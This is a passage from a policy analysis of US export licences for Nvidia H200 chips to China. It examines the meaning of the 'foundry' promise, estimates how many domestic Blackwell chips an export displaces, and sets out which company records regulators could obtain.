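The case for a broad reading starts with the wording of condition (ii), which protects capacity that would otherwise "be used to produce" chips for American users. Companies cannot produce a working accelerator without packaging it, and the exported commodity is the finished H200, not a bare die. In the preamble, BIS also mentioned American "supply capacity" when it stated its aim of keeping China's capabilities from exceeding America's. A wafer-only reading would serve that aim badly in a year when memory and packaging were also in short supply.

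IFP also points out that the export regulations' definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits" covers HBM because it includes some DRAM, such as dies with more than 3,000 TSVs. But BIS used that term in the no-delay promise and different words in the foundry promise. Even if the definition applied to both, it would establish only that American buyers of HBM are among the protected users, not that a memory plant is a foundry.

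The answer depends on who does the work:

The broad reading is better for packaging at TSMC. TSMC is a foundry, and it uses its own packaging lines to produce the chips in question. It makes silicon interposers by patterning wafers, much as it makes chips. TSMC also calls its business "Foundry 2.0", a term that covers both wafer production and advanced packaging, according to a glossary in Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). An exporter could reply that this is a marketing term that BIS did not use.

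Whether the promise covers packaging at an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) is harder to decide, and may depend more on who contracts with whom than on what the companies are called. If TSMC accepts an order and pays ASE to carry out one step, ASE's line is arguably part of the capacity TSMC is selling. If Nvidia contracts directly with Amkor, no foundry is involved in the packaging. The exporter could then avoid the promise, at least on a literal reading, by choosing a different packager for the same chip.

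The narrow reading of "foundry" is much stronger for memory. SK Hynix and Micron design and sell their own memory, so they are not foundries in any usual sense. Samsung runs a foundry business, but its memory plants are separate. Even the widest industry usage, TSMC's 2024 definition of "Foundry 2.0", includes packaging and testing but excludes memory manufacturing.

Courts would probably have few chances to settle the matter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so the phrase would most likely come before a court only if the government tried to punish an exporter for a false certification. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the court would defer to BIS's reading only if it first decided for itself that the wording was genuinely ambiguous.

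In case-by-case review, BIS can weigh a memory shortage and refuse a licence whether or not the exporter has certified anything about memory. Whether the foundry promise covers HBM matters more after approval. If it doesn't, BIS cannot treat an H200 order that took another company's HBM stacks as a breach of the promise. BIS could settle the question for future licences by adding a condition about memory and packaging to each one.

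### Which facts a reviewer could check

The physical quantities are easy to confirm from Nvidia's specifications and the independent laboratory's tests, but the facts that are harder to confirm are in companies' order and production records.

| Fact | Who holds it | How firmly a reviewer could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of stacks in each H200 | Nvidia; the testing laboratory | Firmly |
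| When the memory maker delivered the stacks, and against which order | Nvidia; the memory maker; the packager | Firmly, if the records match |
| Whether other Nvidia chips could have used those stacks | Nvidia | Fairly well, from product designs and production plans |
| What the memory maker would have made instead | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Only as an estimate |
| Which company packaged the chips, and with which CoWoS variant | Nvidia; the packager | Firmly |
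| Packages per wafer and the share that failed | The packager; probably Nvidia | Firmly |
| Who else wanted the packaging slots | TSMC, Amkor or ASE | Partly; requests may exceed real demand |

IFP suggests asking memory makers whether they have committed all their output of the relevant HBM for the next twelve months, and what share of demand they can meet. It also suggests asking TSMC about utilisation for each type of CoWoS. Both are sensible, but the first needs adjusting now that contracts last five years, because a maker may have committed all its output and still let a customer change which type of memory it receives. Reviewers should therefore also ask whether Nvidia can switch its contracted volume between HBM3E and HBM4, and how much notice it must give. If Nvidia can switch, its production plan is the best evidence of what the H200s displaced. If it cannot, stopping the export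 might leave it with HBM3E stacks that Vera Rubin cannot use.

Regulators need to ask more than one company about packaging. TSMC could truthfully report that it packaged no H200s for China even if Amkor had filled its lines with them and sent other customers to TSMC. A reviewer would see this only by comparing both companies' order books over the same months. Nvidia could supply its own bookings at TSMC, Amkor and ASE, but would not know why another customer, such as Broadcom, had moved its work.

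## Estimating how many domestic chips an export displaces

To measure displacement, a reviewer compares two production plans. In one, BIS approves the licence and factories make the export chips. In the other, BIS refuses and the same factories use their wafers, memory and packaging lines for something else. The displacement is the difference in the number of chips that reach American users. Economists call this a counterfactual test because only one plan happens and the reviewer has to estimate the other.

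The reviewer also has to choose a period over which to count displaced chips, because they are often only delayed. If Nvidia puts September's memory stacks into H200s, it may build the Blackwells it had planned for September in October, and October's orders then slip to November. This appears as a loss of chips over a quarter, but new plants may make up the difference over five years. A quarter or a year suits the January 2026 rule better, since the exporter promises not to cause delay.

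### The Institute for Progress's three conditions

BIS published no method for this test, so IFP proposed one. For chips that Nvidia has yet to make, it judges that exports displace American chips if three conditions hold:

1. The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
2. At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
3. Manufacturers would otherwise have used the scarce input in chips for American customers.

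The evidence for shared inputs is the overlap in wafers, memory and packaging described above. That overlap is hard to dispute for Blackwell but looser for newer chips. IFP treats two chips as competing for capacity if they share roughly 70 percent or more of their production equipment, though it describes this threshold as soft.

IFP's evidence of scarcity is mostly what suppliers and customers said in late 2025 and early 2026. Besides the statements from TSMC and the memory makers described above, it cites reports that TSMC could not give Google all the packaging capacity it requested. It also cites reports that Nvidia had dropped its plans for new gaming processors in 2026 and would cut output of some existing ones by as much as 40 percent to save memory for AI chips. If those reports are right, the gaming cuts are better evidence of scarcity than Google's unmet request, because Nvidia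 was giving up sales.

The third condition is the hardest to establish. IFP points to a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025 and to Jensen Huang's March 2026 forecast of at least $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027. Microsoft said in January that demand for its cloud service still exceeded supply, and Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 chips by mid-2026. This is good evidence that American customers would have bought more chips, but weaker evidence that they would have received the wafers and stacks that went into H200s, because buyers in other countries were waiting too.

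IFP concluded that new H200 production for China in 2026 would almost certainly displace American chips. It found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would have the same effect.

### A formula for the number of chips

IFP's conditions give a yes or a no. A short formula turns them into a quantity:

Displaced chips = N × (1 − a) × s × (smallest value of u ÷ v among the binding inputs)

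- N is the number of chips exported.
- a is the share of N that the exporter meets from stock, or from capacity that would not exist without the export order.
- s is the share of the freed capacity that would have gone to end users in the United States.
- u is the amount of an input in one export chip, and v is the amount of the same input in one alternative chip, meaning the chip that manufacturers would have made instead.

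An input is binding if a shortage of it limits how many finished chips companies can make. Suppose memory is short but packaging lines have idle time. Cancelling an H200 order frees some of both. The freed packaging doesn't increase output, because there was already spare capacity. The freed memory lets Nvidia build more Blackwells, and the number depends only on how much memory an H200 and a Blackwell each need.

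When several inputs are binding, the smallest ratio determines the estimate, because Nvidia needs all of them to finish a chip. Adding a binding input can therefore lower the estimate but never raise it. If every input is scarce, all the parts for the replacement chips have to come from the cancelled order, and the first part to run out limits how many Nvidia can make.

The ratio can also be zero. If the alternative chip is short of an input that the export chip does not use, cancelling the export frees none of that input. This possibility is central to several replies to IFP.

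### 100,000 H200s against Blackwell B200s

A single large Chinese buyer might order 100,000 H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the US-licensed allowance of ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, at up to that number. The B200 is the natural alternative to manufacture, since it shares the most inputs with the H200. Besides its two processor dies, the B200 has eight HBM3E stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

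The wafer ratio is one die to two, or 0.5. Yield assumptions left the wafer count for 100,000 H200s between 2,000 and 3,800, but they hardly affect this ratio. The two chips use dies of about the same size from the same process family, so a poor yield raises the number of wafers needed for both by a similar proportion. The memory ratio is six stacks to eight, or 0.75.

The B200's two dies of about 814 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each cover about 2,600 square millimetres. With the same allowance for gaps as for the H200, its interposer is about 2,870 square millimetres. A wafer holds 16 of these in a straight grid, against 28 for the H200, so the packaging ratio is 16 ÷ 28, or 0.57. The dies-per-wafer formula gives about 0.48 instead, so packaging could be marginally the tighter limit. The calculation also assumes that a line that packages H200s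 can package B200s, which is only partly true.

The table gives the result for 100,000 newly made H200s if all the freed capacity would have gone to American users (a = 0 and s = 1). It converts chips to TPP at 36,000 per B200, which is IFP's figure of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second multiplied by eight.

| Binding input | In one H200 | In one B200 | Ratio | B200s displaced | TPP displaced |
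|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers only | 1 die | 2 dies | 0.50 | 50,000 | 1.80 billion |
| HBM only | 6 stacks | 8 stacks | 0.75 | 75,000 | 2.70 billion |
| Packaging only | 1/28 wafer | 1/16 wafer | 0.57 | 57,000 | 2.06 billion |
| All three | | | 0.50 | 50,000 | 1.80 billion |

The exported H200s have a combined TPP of 1.58 billion, so American users would lose between 1.14 and 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. If Nvidia filled the whole order from stock, a would be 1 and the displacement would be zero in every row.

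IFP's best-known figures, 75,000 B200s per 100,000 H200s and a loss of 1.7 times China's gain, match the row where HBM is the only constraint. IFP presents them as the largest possible trade-off, but they do not fit easily with its own evidence that wafers, memory and packaging were all badly short. Nvidia would need 150,000 dies to build 75,000 B200s, and cancelling the H200s would free capacity for only 100,000. The other 50,000 would require roughly 1,250 more wafers, at 40 good dies each, and Nvidia would also need about 1,100 more packaging wafers. If TSMC's lines were completely full, Nvidia could get this capacity only by taking it from other customers.

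There is still a good argument that memory was the main limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. It calls advanced logic a softer constraint, because AI chip designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers and could outbid makers of phone and computer chips for more. By the estimate used above, the extra 1,250 wafers are about a quarter of a day of TSMC's output in the 5-nanometre family. If Nvidia could buy them, 75,000 is the better estimate for Blackwells. But the customer it outbid would then make fewer phone or computer chips, and some of the lost chips would have gone to American users, whom the foundry promise also protects.

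Epoch's data end in 2025, and the later evidence described above is mixed. Some SK Hynix customers' preference for shorter stacks suggests that memory was the scarcest input in late 2026, but TSMC was also short of packaging. A range of 50,000 to 75,000 is reasonable for newly made chips, and the true figure is probably in the upper half.

If Nvidia doesn't use all the freed parts, another designer may use the rest. In the case where all three inputs are binding, 50,000 B200s would use 400,000 of the 600,000 memory stacks. AMD could put some of the remaining 200,000 into MI325Xs, if it had the wafers. A calculation based on only one alternative chip can therefore understate the loss when inputs are left over. A reviewer with full production plans could work out the best mix of chips, but nobody outside the companies has that data.

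### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the case where all three inputs are binding, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chips displaced | TPP displaced | Loss relative to China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 B200s | 1.80 billion | 1.14 |
| Only HBM is binding | 75,000 B200s | 2.70 billion | 1.71 |
| 75 percent of freed capacity goes to American users | 37,500 B200s | 1.35 billion | 0.85 |
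| Half the order comes from stock | 25,000 B200s | 0.90 billion | 0.57 |
| The whole order comes from stock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The alternative is the B300 | 49,000 B300s | about 2.6 billion | about 1.7 |

The estimate depends most on how much of an order is met from stock, which can plausibly be anything from none to all of it. Suppose Nvidia exported all 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the cap would allow. If 700,000 came from the stock it reportedly held at the end of 2025, Nvidia would have to make 150,000 more, displacing 75,000 B200s. If it had to make all 850,000, it would displace 425,000 B200s. Nvidia's stock records would narrow that range more than any improvement in the estimates of wafers or memory.

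The share going to American users is harder to estimate. IFP's figure of 75 percent is the American share of the world's AI computing power, and the American share of the next batch of Blackwells may differ. The large American cloud companies dominated Nvidia's backlog, which suggests a higher share, but they also install chips abroad, which the rule does not count as use in the United States. The think tank ITIF put the American share of global data-centre capacity at 44 percent, though that figure seems to cover data centres of every kind. At 75 percent, with all three inputs binding, American users would lose less computing power than China gained. IFP's claim that the United States loses more than China gains from every H200 is therefore less certain than its claim that the United States loses some.

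The choice of alternative chip hardly changes the number of chips displaced but greatly affects the computing power displaced. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the B300 already made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It has 288 gigabytes of memory against the H200's 141, so the memory ratio falls to 0.49, just below the wafer ratio. But according to SemiAnalysis, it is more than 50 percent faster than the B200 on 4-bit numbers, which implies a TPP of at least 54,000, since BIS uses the bit length that gives the highest figure. The B300 needs taller memory stacks than the H200, so memory makers would have to change their output before B300 production could benefit. IFP found even larger losses for other designers' chips, nearly twice China's gain for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3 and about 2.6 times for Microsoft's Maia 200. Those estimates assume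 that memory is the only constraint, and the MI355X and Trainium3 use a different 8-bit number format, so the comparison is rough.

These differences in size matter less for the certification than for officials' discretionary decisions, such as whether to approve part of an order. Neither promise in condition (ii) sets a minimum amount, so displacing 25,000 chips would be as much a breach as displacing 75,000.

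### Sales from stock

The formula gives zero for chips exported from stock because those chips have already been made. These exports can still leave American users with fewer chips, and reviewers can estimate that loss separately by multiplying the number of chips exported from stock by the share that American users would otherwise have bought. If that share were 10 percent, exporting 100,000 H200s from stock would leave American users with 10,000 fewer H200s, a loss of about 0.16 billion TPP.

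IFP found conflicting evidence on how large that share is. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Yet Nvidia said its older chips were sold out in the cloud, and the median H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00 during 2025. American companies apparently wanted to use H200s but were reluctant to buy them. One likely reason is that a cloud company with limited power and floor space gets more from a new data centre by filling it with Blackwells.

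Price differences also complicate the estimate. Chinese customers were reportedly offered H200s at about $27,000 each, while online sellers in the United States charged $30,000 to $34,000 and some large buyers paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000. IFP argues that a sale from stock diverts chips if even one American customer would have paid the Chinese price but could not get that price. By that standard, almost any large sale would count as diversion, since some small buyer paying $32,000 would surely prefer to pay $27,000. However, condition (ii) does not mention price, and a customer that finds the American price too high has placed no order that the exporter could delay. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that did not pass, would have addressed this with a fair-pricing provision.

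Reviewers also need a cut-off date for what counts as stock. Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia finished 63 percent of its 700,000 spare H200s in the second half of 2025, when Epoch estimates that the supply of HBM was extremely tight. Making them may well have displaced Blackwells at the time, but refusing a licence now would not reverse that. However, if Nvidia could count every finished chip as stock, it could avoid the test by making H200s before it applied. IFP proposes assessing for diversion the chips that Nvidia made from early January 2026 onwards, which is a sensible cut-off because exporters have known the terms since then.

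### Replies that change a term in the formula

An Nvidia spokesperson said that licensed H200 sales to China "will have no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", according to a Reuters story published by Malay Mail, *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on H200 chip order* (2026). This amounts to claiming that a is 1, or that s is zero for Nvidia's own customers. The claim was plausible for the first shipments, which Nvidia planned to fill from stock. But the Chinese orders came to about three times the stock, and Reuters's sources said that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more. In March, Tom's Hardware reported Huang as saying that Nvidia was restarting H200 manufacturing after receiving Chinese orders. The spokesperson's statement could still be true if Nvidia obtained extra capacity for those orders, but other designers' American customers would then lose supply.

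Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester expected the effect to be small for a different reason. He told Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China* that China was giving priority to its own chips and that the H200 was less attractive than Blackwell, so most business customers elsewhere would see little disruption. His argument implies a small N, which would mean little lost capacity however tight the supply chain. He was wrong about what Chinese companies wanted, given the orders Reuters reported weeks later, but more accurate about what they would receive, because Beijing restricted imports. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) disagreed about any order that does go ahead, arguing that extra Chinese demand competes directly with existing customers when supply is short.

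The argument that older lines have no better use affects the displacement ratio because the H200 uses CoWoS-S packaging and Blackwell uses CoWoS-L. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* noted that SPIL, an ASE subsidiary, was one of the few outside packagers licensed to do CoWoS-S work. Epoch AI mentions industry reports of CoWoS-S inventory building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed tight. If CoWoS-L is what limits Blackwell production, cancelling H200s at Amkor frees none of it, so Nvidia makes no additional Blackwells and the ratio is zero.

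This is the best technical reply to IFP, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that CoWoS-S lines cannot be converted to CoWoS-L, yet TSMC has been converting them on a large scale. The second is that CoWoS-L capacity is the limit on Blackwell production. If memory is the limit, spare CoWoS-S lines do not prevent displacement, because H200s still use memory stacks that Blackwells need. Even if Nvidia could not use the memory freed by making fewer H200s, AMD's MI325X takes the same stacks and could use the same kind of packaging.

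Howell's argument in the CSIS commentary that the H200 and Vera Rubin have separate supply chains also implies a ratio of zero. He is probably right over a few months, but over a year or more the ratio rises above zero as suppliers shift equipment to newer generations. Howell also says that Nvidia is prioritizing capacity for Rubin over the H200. That is hard to reconcile with separate supply chains, because Nvidia would not need to set priorities between chips that shared no inputs.

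Howell adds that the 25 percent tariff gives Nvidia a reason to serve American customers first. That would reduce N if Nvidia had to absorb the cost. TechInsights, however, thought tight supply could let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the tariff or more, which would remove the incentive.

A shortage of electricity could also reduce the loss. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* notes that Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have both described power, rather than chips, as the biggest bottleneck for AI. If American data centres lacked the power to run more Blackwells, their owners would have bought fewer of them, and s would be lower. The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that buyers still wanted more chips, since Microsoft was short of them in January, but TSMC was worried enough about idle chips to inspect its customers'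 sites.

The argument about revenue partly concerns *a*. If profits from China paid for factories that would not otherwise exist, the new output would offset some of the loss. This is unlikely in 2026. At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s would bring in $2.7 billion, compared with the $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin sales that Huang expected through 2027. Nvidia already had ample reason to pay for more capacity, and packaging equipment ordered with the proceeds would take most of a year to arrive. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

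### Replies that concern a different question

ITIF mainly argues that export revenue pays for research into future chips, and that selling to China takes customers from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. These could be good reasons to approve exports even if every H200 displaced a Blackwell, but they are not evidence of how many Blackwells an H200 displaces, and an exporter could not use them to support its certification.

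Howell also objects more broadly to having any supply condition. He argues that the government should not direct the production decisions of private companies, and says that American regulation of transport and telecommunications before the 1970s produced worse results than markets did. This objection would be just as strong if reviewers could measure displacement perfectly.

Some arguments against the exports have just as little to do with the test. In an earlier report, IFP estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling, and that unrestricted H200 sales could cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. China would gain the same computing power from those H200s even if Nvidia had made them all before the rule existed and no American customer had wanted them.

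## What records reviewers can obtain

BIS can ask Nvidia, as the applicant, for the stock records and production plans that matter most for estimating displacement. Records held by TSMC, the memory makers and rival designers are harder to get, and the reports that foundries already send to BIS leave out the companies that design most AI chips.

### The applicant's own files

Condition (ii) requires "necessary supporting data", but BIS did not list the documents it expects. Reviewers could start with Nvidia's order book, which should record the order date, promised delivery date, any changes to that date and the arrival date for each American order. If promised dates slipped after Nvidia accepted a Chinese order, the reviewer has direct evidence of delay. The order book leaves out customers who never placed an order or who buy from rivals, and it may not name the end user when chips are sold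 through server makers.

The shipment counts under condition (i) are poor evidence of delay, because a company can ship a record number of chips and still deliver most of them late.

A history of quoted lead times would supply the baseline that the regulation lacks. A reviewer would want the monthly delivery times Nvidia quoted for each product, starting well before the Chinese order, with manufacturing time separated from time in the queue. The quotes would show when waiting times lengthened, but a surge in American demand could lengthen them as easily as an export order.

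Foundry purchase orders are the most direct evidence of a decision to make one chip in place of another. Suppose Nvidia had planned to use 10,000 wafers in one quarter, all for Blackwells, and switched 1,500 of them to H200s after a Chinese order. At 40 good dies a wafer, those 1,500 wafers would yield 60,000 dies, enough for 60,000 H200s or 30,000 B200s. The reviewer could then check whether deliveries to American customers fell behind about two quarters later. If Nvidia instead kept its 10,000 Blackwell wafers and obtained 1,500 more for the H200s, the reviewer could not tell from its files whether another TSMC customer lost those wafers.

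Stock records are simpler. They should give the number of finished H200s, unpackaged dies and memory stacks on a given date, and when the factories made them. A reviewer could use these records to separate chips made before January 2026 from later ones.

An applicant chooses which documents to submit and can tailor a summary to its licence application. Planning files and quotations from before President Trump's December 2025 announcement are more trustworthy because nobody had a reason to write them for BIS. A careful reviewer would ask for those files in their original form.

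### What BIS can demand

BIS has its strongest power before it grants a licence. It can ask the applicant for more information without a subpoena, stop the review clock while it waits, and refuse the application if the answer is inadequate.

BIS can require reports after approval as a condition of the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, the part of the export regulations on special reports, already requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to report each shipment by the end of the following month, with the end user's contact details, the waybill number, and the machines' model and serial numbers. For H200s, BIS could follow this model and add the date TSMC started the wafers, the date the memory maker delivered the stacks, the name of the packager, and an updated list of late American orders. These reports would partly make up for a certificate that the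 exporter may sign only once in four years.

The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS inspect and obtain books and records from anyone subject to the act, and compel documents or testimony by subpoena, which a federal court can enforce. Exporters must keep records of export transactions for five years, including contracts, invoices and correspondence. Nvidia's sales to American customers are not exports, so it is doubtful that this duty covers the order book that would prove or disprove a delay. BIS could remove the doubt with a licence condition requiring the exporter to keep the order book.

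The Paperwork Reduction Act limits how widely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a standard questionnaire. An agency normally needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, and the government presumes that a request to most of an industry meets that threshold. BIS repeats in the preamble to the January 2026 rule that nobody can be penalised for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid clearance number. The clearance BIS already has for licence forms covers questions to one applicant about its own application, but it might not cover the same questions sent to all three HBM makers. Investigations of particular companies are exempt from the clearance requirement.

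Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle. The H200 is subject to US export law even when it is made in Taiwan, because its manufacture depends on American technology, and BIS could subpoena TSMC's American subsidiaries. But before ordering the release of order books kept in Taiwan, a court would still have to consider who controls them and whether Taiwanese law or customer contracts forbid disclosure. BIS may do better by asking the companies for records. Since the end of 2025, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have needed BIS licences, granted a year at a time, to bring American equipment into their plants in China, so they would be reluctant to refuse a reasonable request.

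BIS could also collect much of TSMC's allocation record from TSMC's American customers. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from customers based in North America. AMD, Broadcom, Apple and Qualcomm know how many wafers they requested, how many TSMC offered them and when the offer changed. If Nvidia's H200 orders rose in the same month that TSMC cut an offer to AMD, a reviewer would have a lead, though not yet proof. Amkor and Micron are American too, so BIS can question a major packager and one of the three HBM makers under the same law.

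The Export Control Reform Act protects information in licence files from public disclosure, which should make companies more willing to supply it. The same protection keeps outside analysts from checking BIS's conclusions.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires foundries to report some of their sales under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through intermediaries that misstated what the chips could do. Investigators had recently found TSMC-made dies inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC had reportedly made them for another Chinese designer.

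The rule works by presumption. When a foundry or an OSAT exports a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors (a three-dimensional design used in advanced chips), BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The company must then follow the licensing rules for such chips unless it overcomes the presumption. It could originally do so in any of these ways:

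- An "approved" or "authorized" designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the control threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved OSAT packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

For parts without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. On a process that fits 130 million per square millimetre, a package with one 200-square-millimetre die counts as 26 billion transistors and is under the limit, while a package with two counts as 52 billion and exceeds it.

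BIS initially named 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It also approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Amkor and ASE. "Authorized" designers have a lesser status. They must be based in Taiwan or certain countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information, which the foundry passes to BIS.

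### What the quarterly reports contain

The foundry reports to BIS every quarter on the controlled or presumptively controlled chips it makes for authorized designers. Under section 743.9 of the regulations, each report contains:

- the name and address of the foundry, and the name, address and contact person of the designer;
- a completed vetting form, which covers the designer's legitimacy, its corporate relatives, any match with government watch lists, and warning signs such as overpayment or a freight company listed as the final destination;
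- for each category of controlled chip, the designer, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold to that designer in the quarter.

A report is due 30 days after the quarter ends. It does not have to include wafer starts, total capacity, unfilled orders, prices, delivery dates or the eventual user of the chips.

The foundry's reports omit Nvidia, the exporter, and almost every American company that competes with it for wafers. The duty to report applies only to authorized designers, and the foundry may leave out any that BIS has since approved. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the large cloud companies that design their own accelerators were on the approved list from the first day. If the reports covered every designer, a reviewer could use the quantities to see whether TSMC's sales of H200 dies rose while its sales of Blackwell or AMD dies fell.

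Even complete reports would show only what TSMC sold, not whether AMD had asked for twice as much or Nvidia had given up a reservation. A foundry that sold bare dies could not separate H200s from H100s, because both use the same die. A quarterly sales figure mostly reflects decisions made in the previous quarter, because processing takes time.

When it explained the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that contracts could forbid foundries from analysing confidential material such as a customer's design file. It therefore preferred facts that a foundry can verify, such as the process node.

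In the preamble, BIS reserved the right to impose further reporting requirements on approved designers and OSATs that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. To use that right here, it would have to argue that a shortage of chips for American users is such a concern, which is plausible given the reasons it offered for the January 2026 rule. Companies that apply for approved status must also agree to on-site reviews by American officials, but these reviews are for checking compliance with export rules. Nvidia and the other original companies may never have signed that undertaking, because BIS itself put them on the list.

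### Changes in April and November 2026

The 2025 rule required designers to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to keep authorized status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more applications and 20 more approved designers. The extension did not change the contents of the quarterly reports.

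The amendment kept more designers within the reports for another eight months. Over the longer term, though, the system reduces reporting, because BIS receives less data each time it approves a designer. Unless BIS extends the deadline again, the reports may cover little more than recent applicants by the middle of 2027.

The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries and OSATs can no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or a country group that BIS treats as higher risk. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. A separate provision requires a licence, for all destinations, for any controlled data-centre chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland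 & Knight notes that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

These changes give BIS more information about small and unfamiliar designers, but nothing new about Nvidia's competitors, which were already approved. The rule's new record-keeping duties concern users. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer about the remote-access limits and keep a record of the warning.

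### Securities filings and customs data

Securities filings are public, and a company that misstates them risks prosecution and lawsuits. Nvidia reports its total supply commitments and its inventory every quarter, dividing the inventory into raw materials, work in progress and finished goods. A sharp fall in finished goods during a quarter of heavy exports to China would support a claim that the chips came from stock. But the figures are in dollars and combine all products. Filings tend to mention a single chip only when it causes a large loss. In May 2025 Nvidia disclosed a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip made for China, after the US government began to require a licence to export it. The filing gave the cost of the surplus inventory and purchase obligations but not the number of wafers they represented.

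TSMC publishes its revenue each month. It also reports the share of annual revenue that comes from each customer above 10 percent, without naming the customer. A reviewer could use these figures to check a company's account of its total purchases, but not to trace an individual order.

Customs records are more precise about shipments. American exporters file electronic declarations that give the consignee, quantity, value and licence number. BIS can use these filings directly and already does so in its reports on conventional arms exports. H200s bound for China should also appear in import records, because they have to enter the United States for laboratory testing. Matching imports to exports would show how many licensed chips had left and how long they had been in the country. These records cover only finished chips, so they would not show when TSMC started the wafer or which other customers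 wanted it.

Published trade statistics are coarse because one commodity code can cover many kinds of processor. Analysts use South Korea's monthly memory exports to Taiwan as a rough guide to deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These figures could show a change in the total flow of memory to packagers in Taiwan, but not which accelerator received it.

### Industry surveys and the 2021 request

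Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the supply of goods for national defence, gives the government a broader power to demand information from companies. BIS's Office of Technology Evaluation uses this power to survey whole industries. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual who refuses can face up to a year in prison. The act restricts publication of confidential answers.

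BIS could survey Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amkor and Micron with the same questions about the same months, which would give it information no single licence file contains. The answers would show which customers had asked for wafers, memory and packaging, and what suppliers had offered them. Surveys are slow, though, so BIS would do better to run one every quarter than to start one when an application arrives. Respondents also may not know the answers. After surveying companies about older types of chip, Commerce found in 2024 that about half could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

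Commerce tried a voluntary version in September 2021, during the shortage that stopped production at many car plants. It asked chipmakers, designers and distributors to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. Several of the questions would suit a capacity review:

- Which products had the largest backlog of orders?
- Who were the top three customers for each leading product, and what share of its sales did each take?
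- What were lead times in 2019 and now, at each stage of production?
- How many days of inventory did the company hold?
- If demand exceeded capacity, how did the company allocate supply?

Companies in Asia feared that the request would expose their customers' secrets to American competitors. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the government had other tools if companies did not respond, which many took to mean the Defense Production Act. Taiwan's economy ministry said it would support its companies against unreasonable demands.

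TSMC answered by the deadline, with one public file and others marked confidential. It said it had disclosed no data about specific customers. Samsung and SK Hynix also responded, and the Korean press reported that they had withheld customers' names and described buyers by industry instead. Commerce received more than 150 responses in all, including from nearly every major chip producer.

In January 2022, Commerce reported that chip users' median inventory of important products had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to fewer than five, and that plants were running at more than 90 percent of capacity. It concluded that the main bottleneck was wafer capacity. Commerce was therefore able to establish through a voluntary request that chips were scarce and at which stage. But TSMC did not name the customers who went short, and a reviewer would need those names to test the foundry promise. Naming them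 could breach TSMC's contracts, so a legal order might help TSMC as much as BIS by giving it a defence against its customers' complaints.

### What other governments can require

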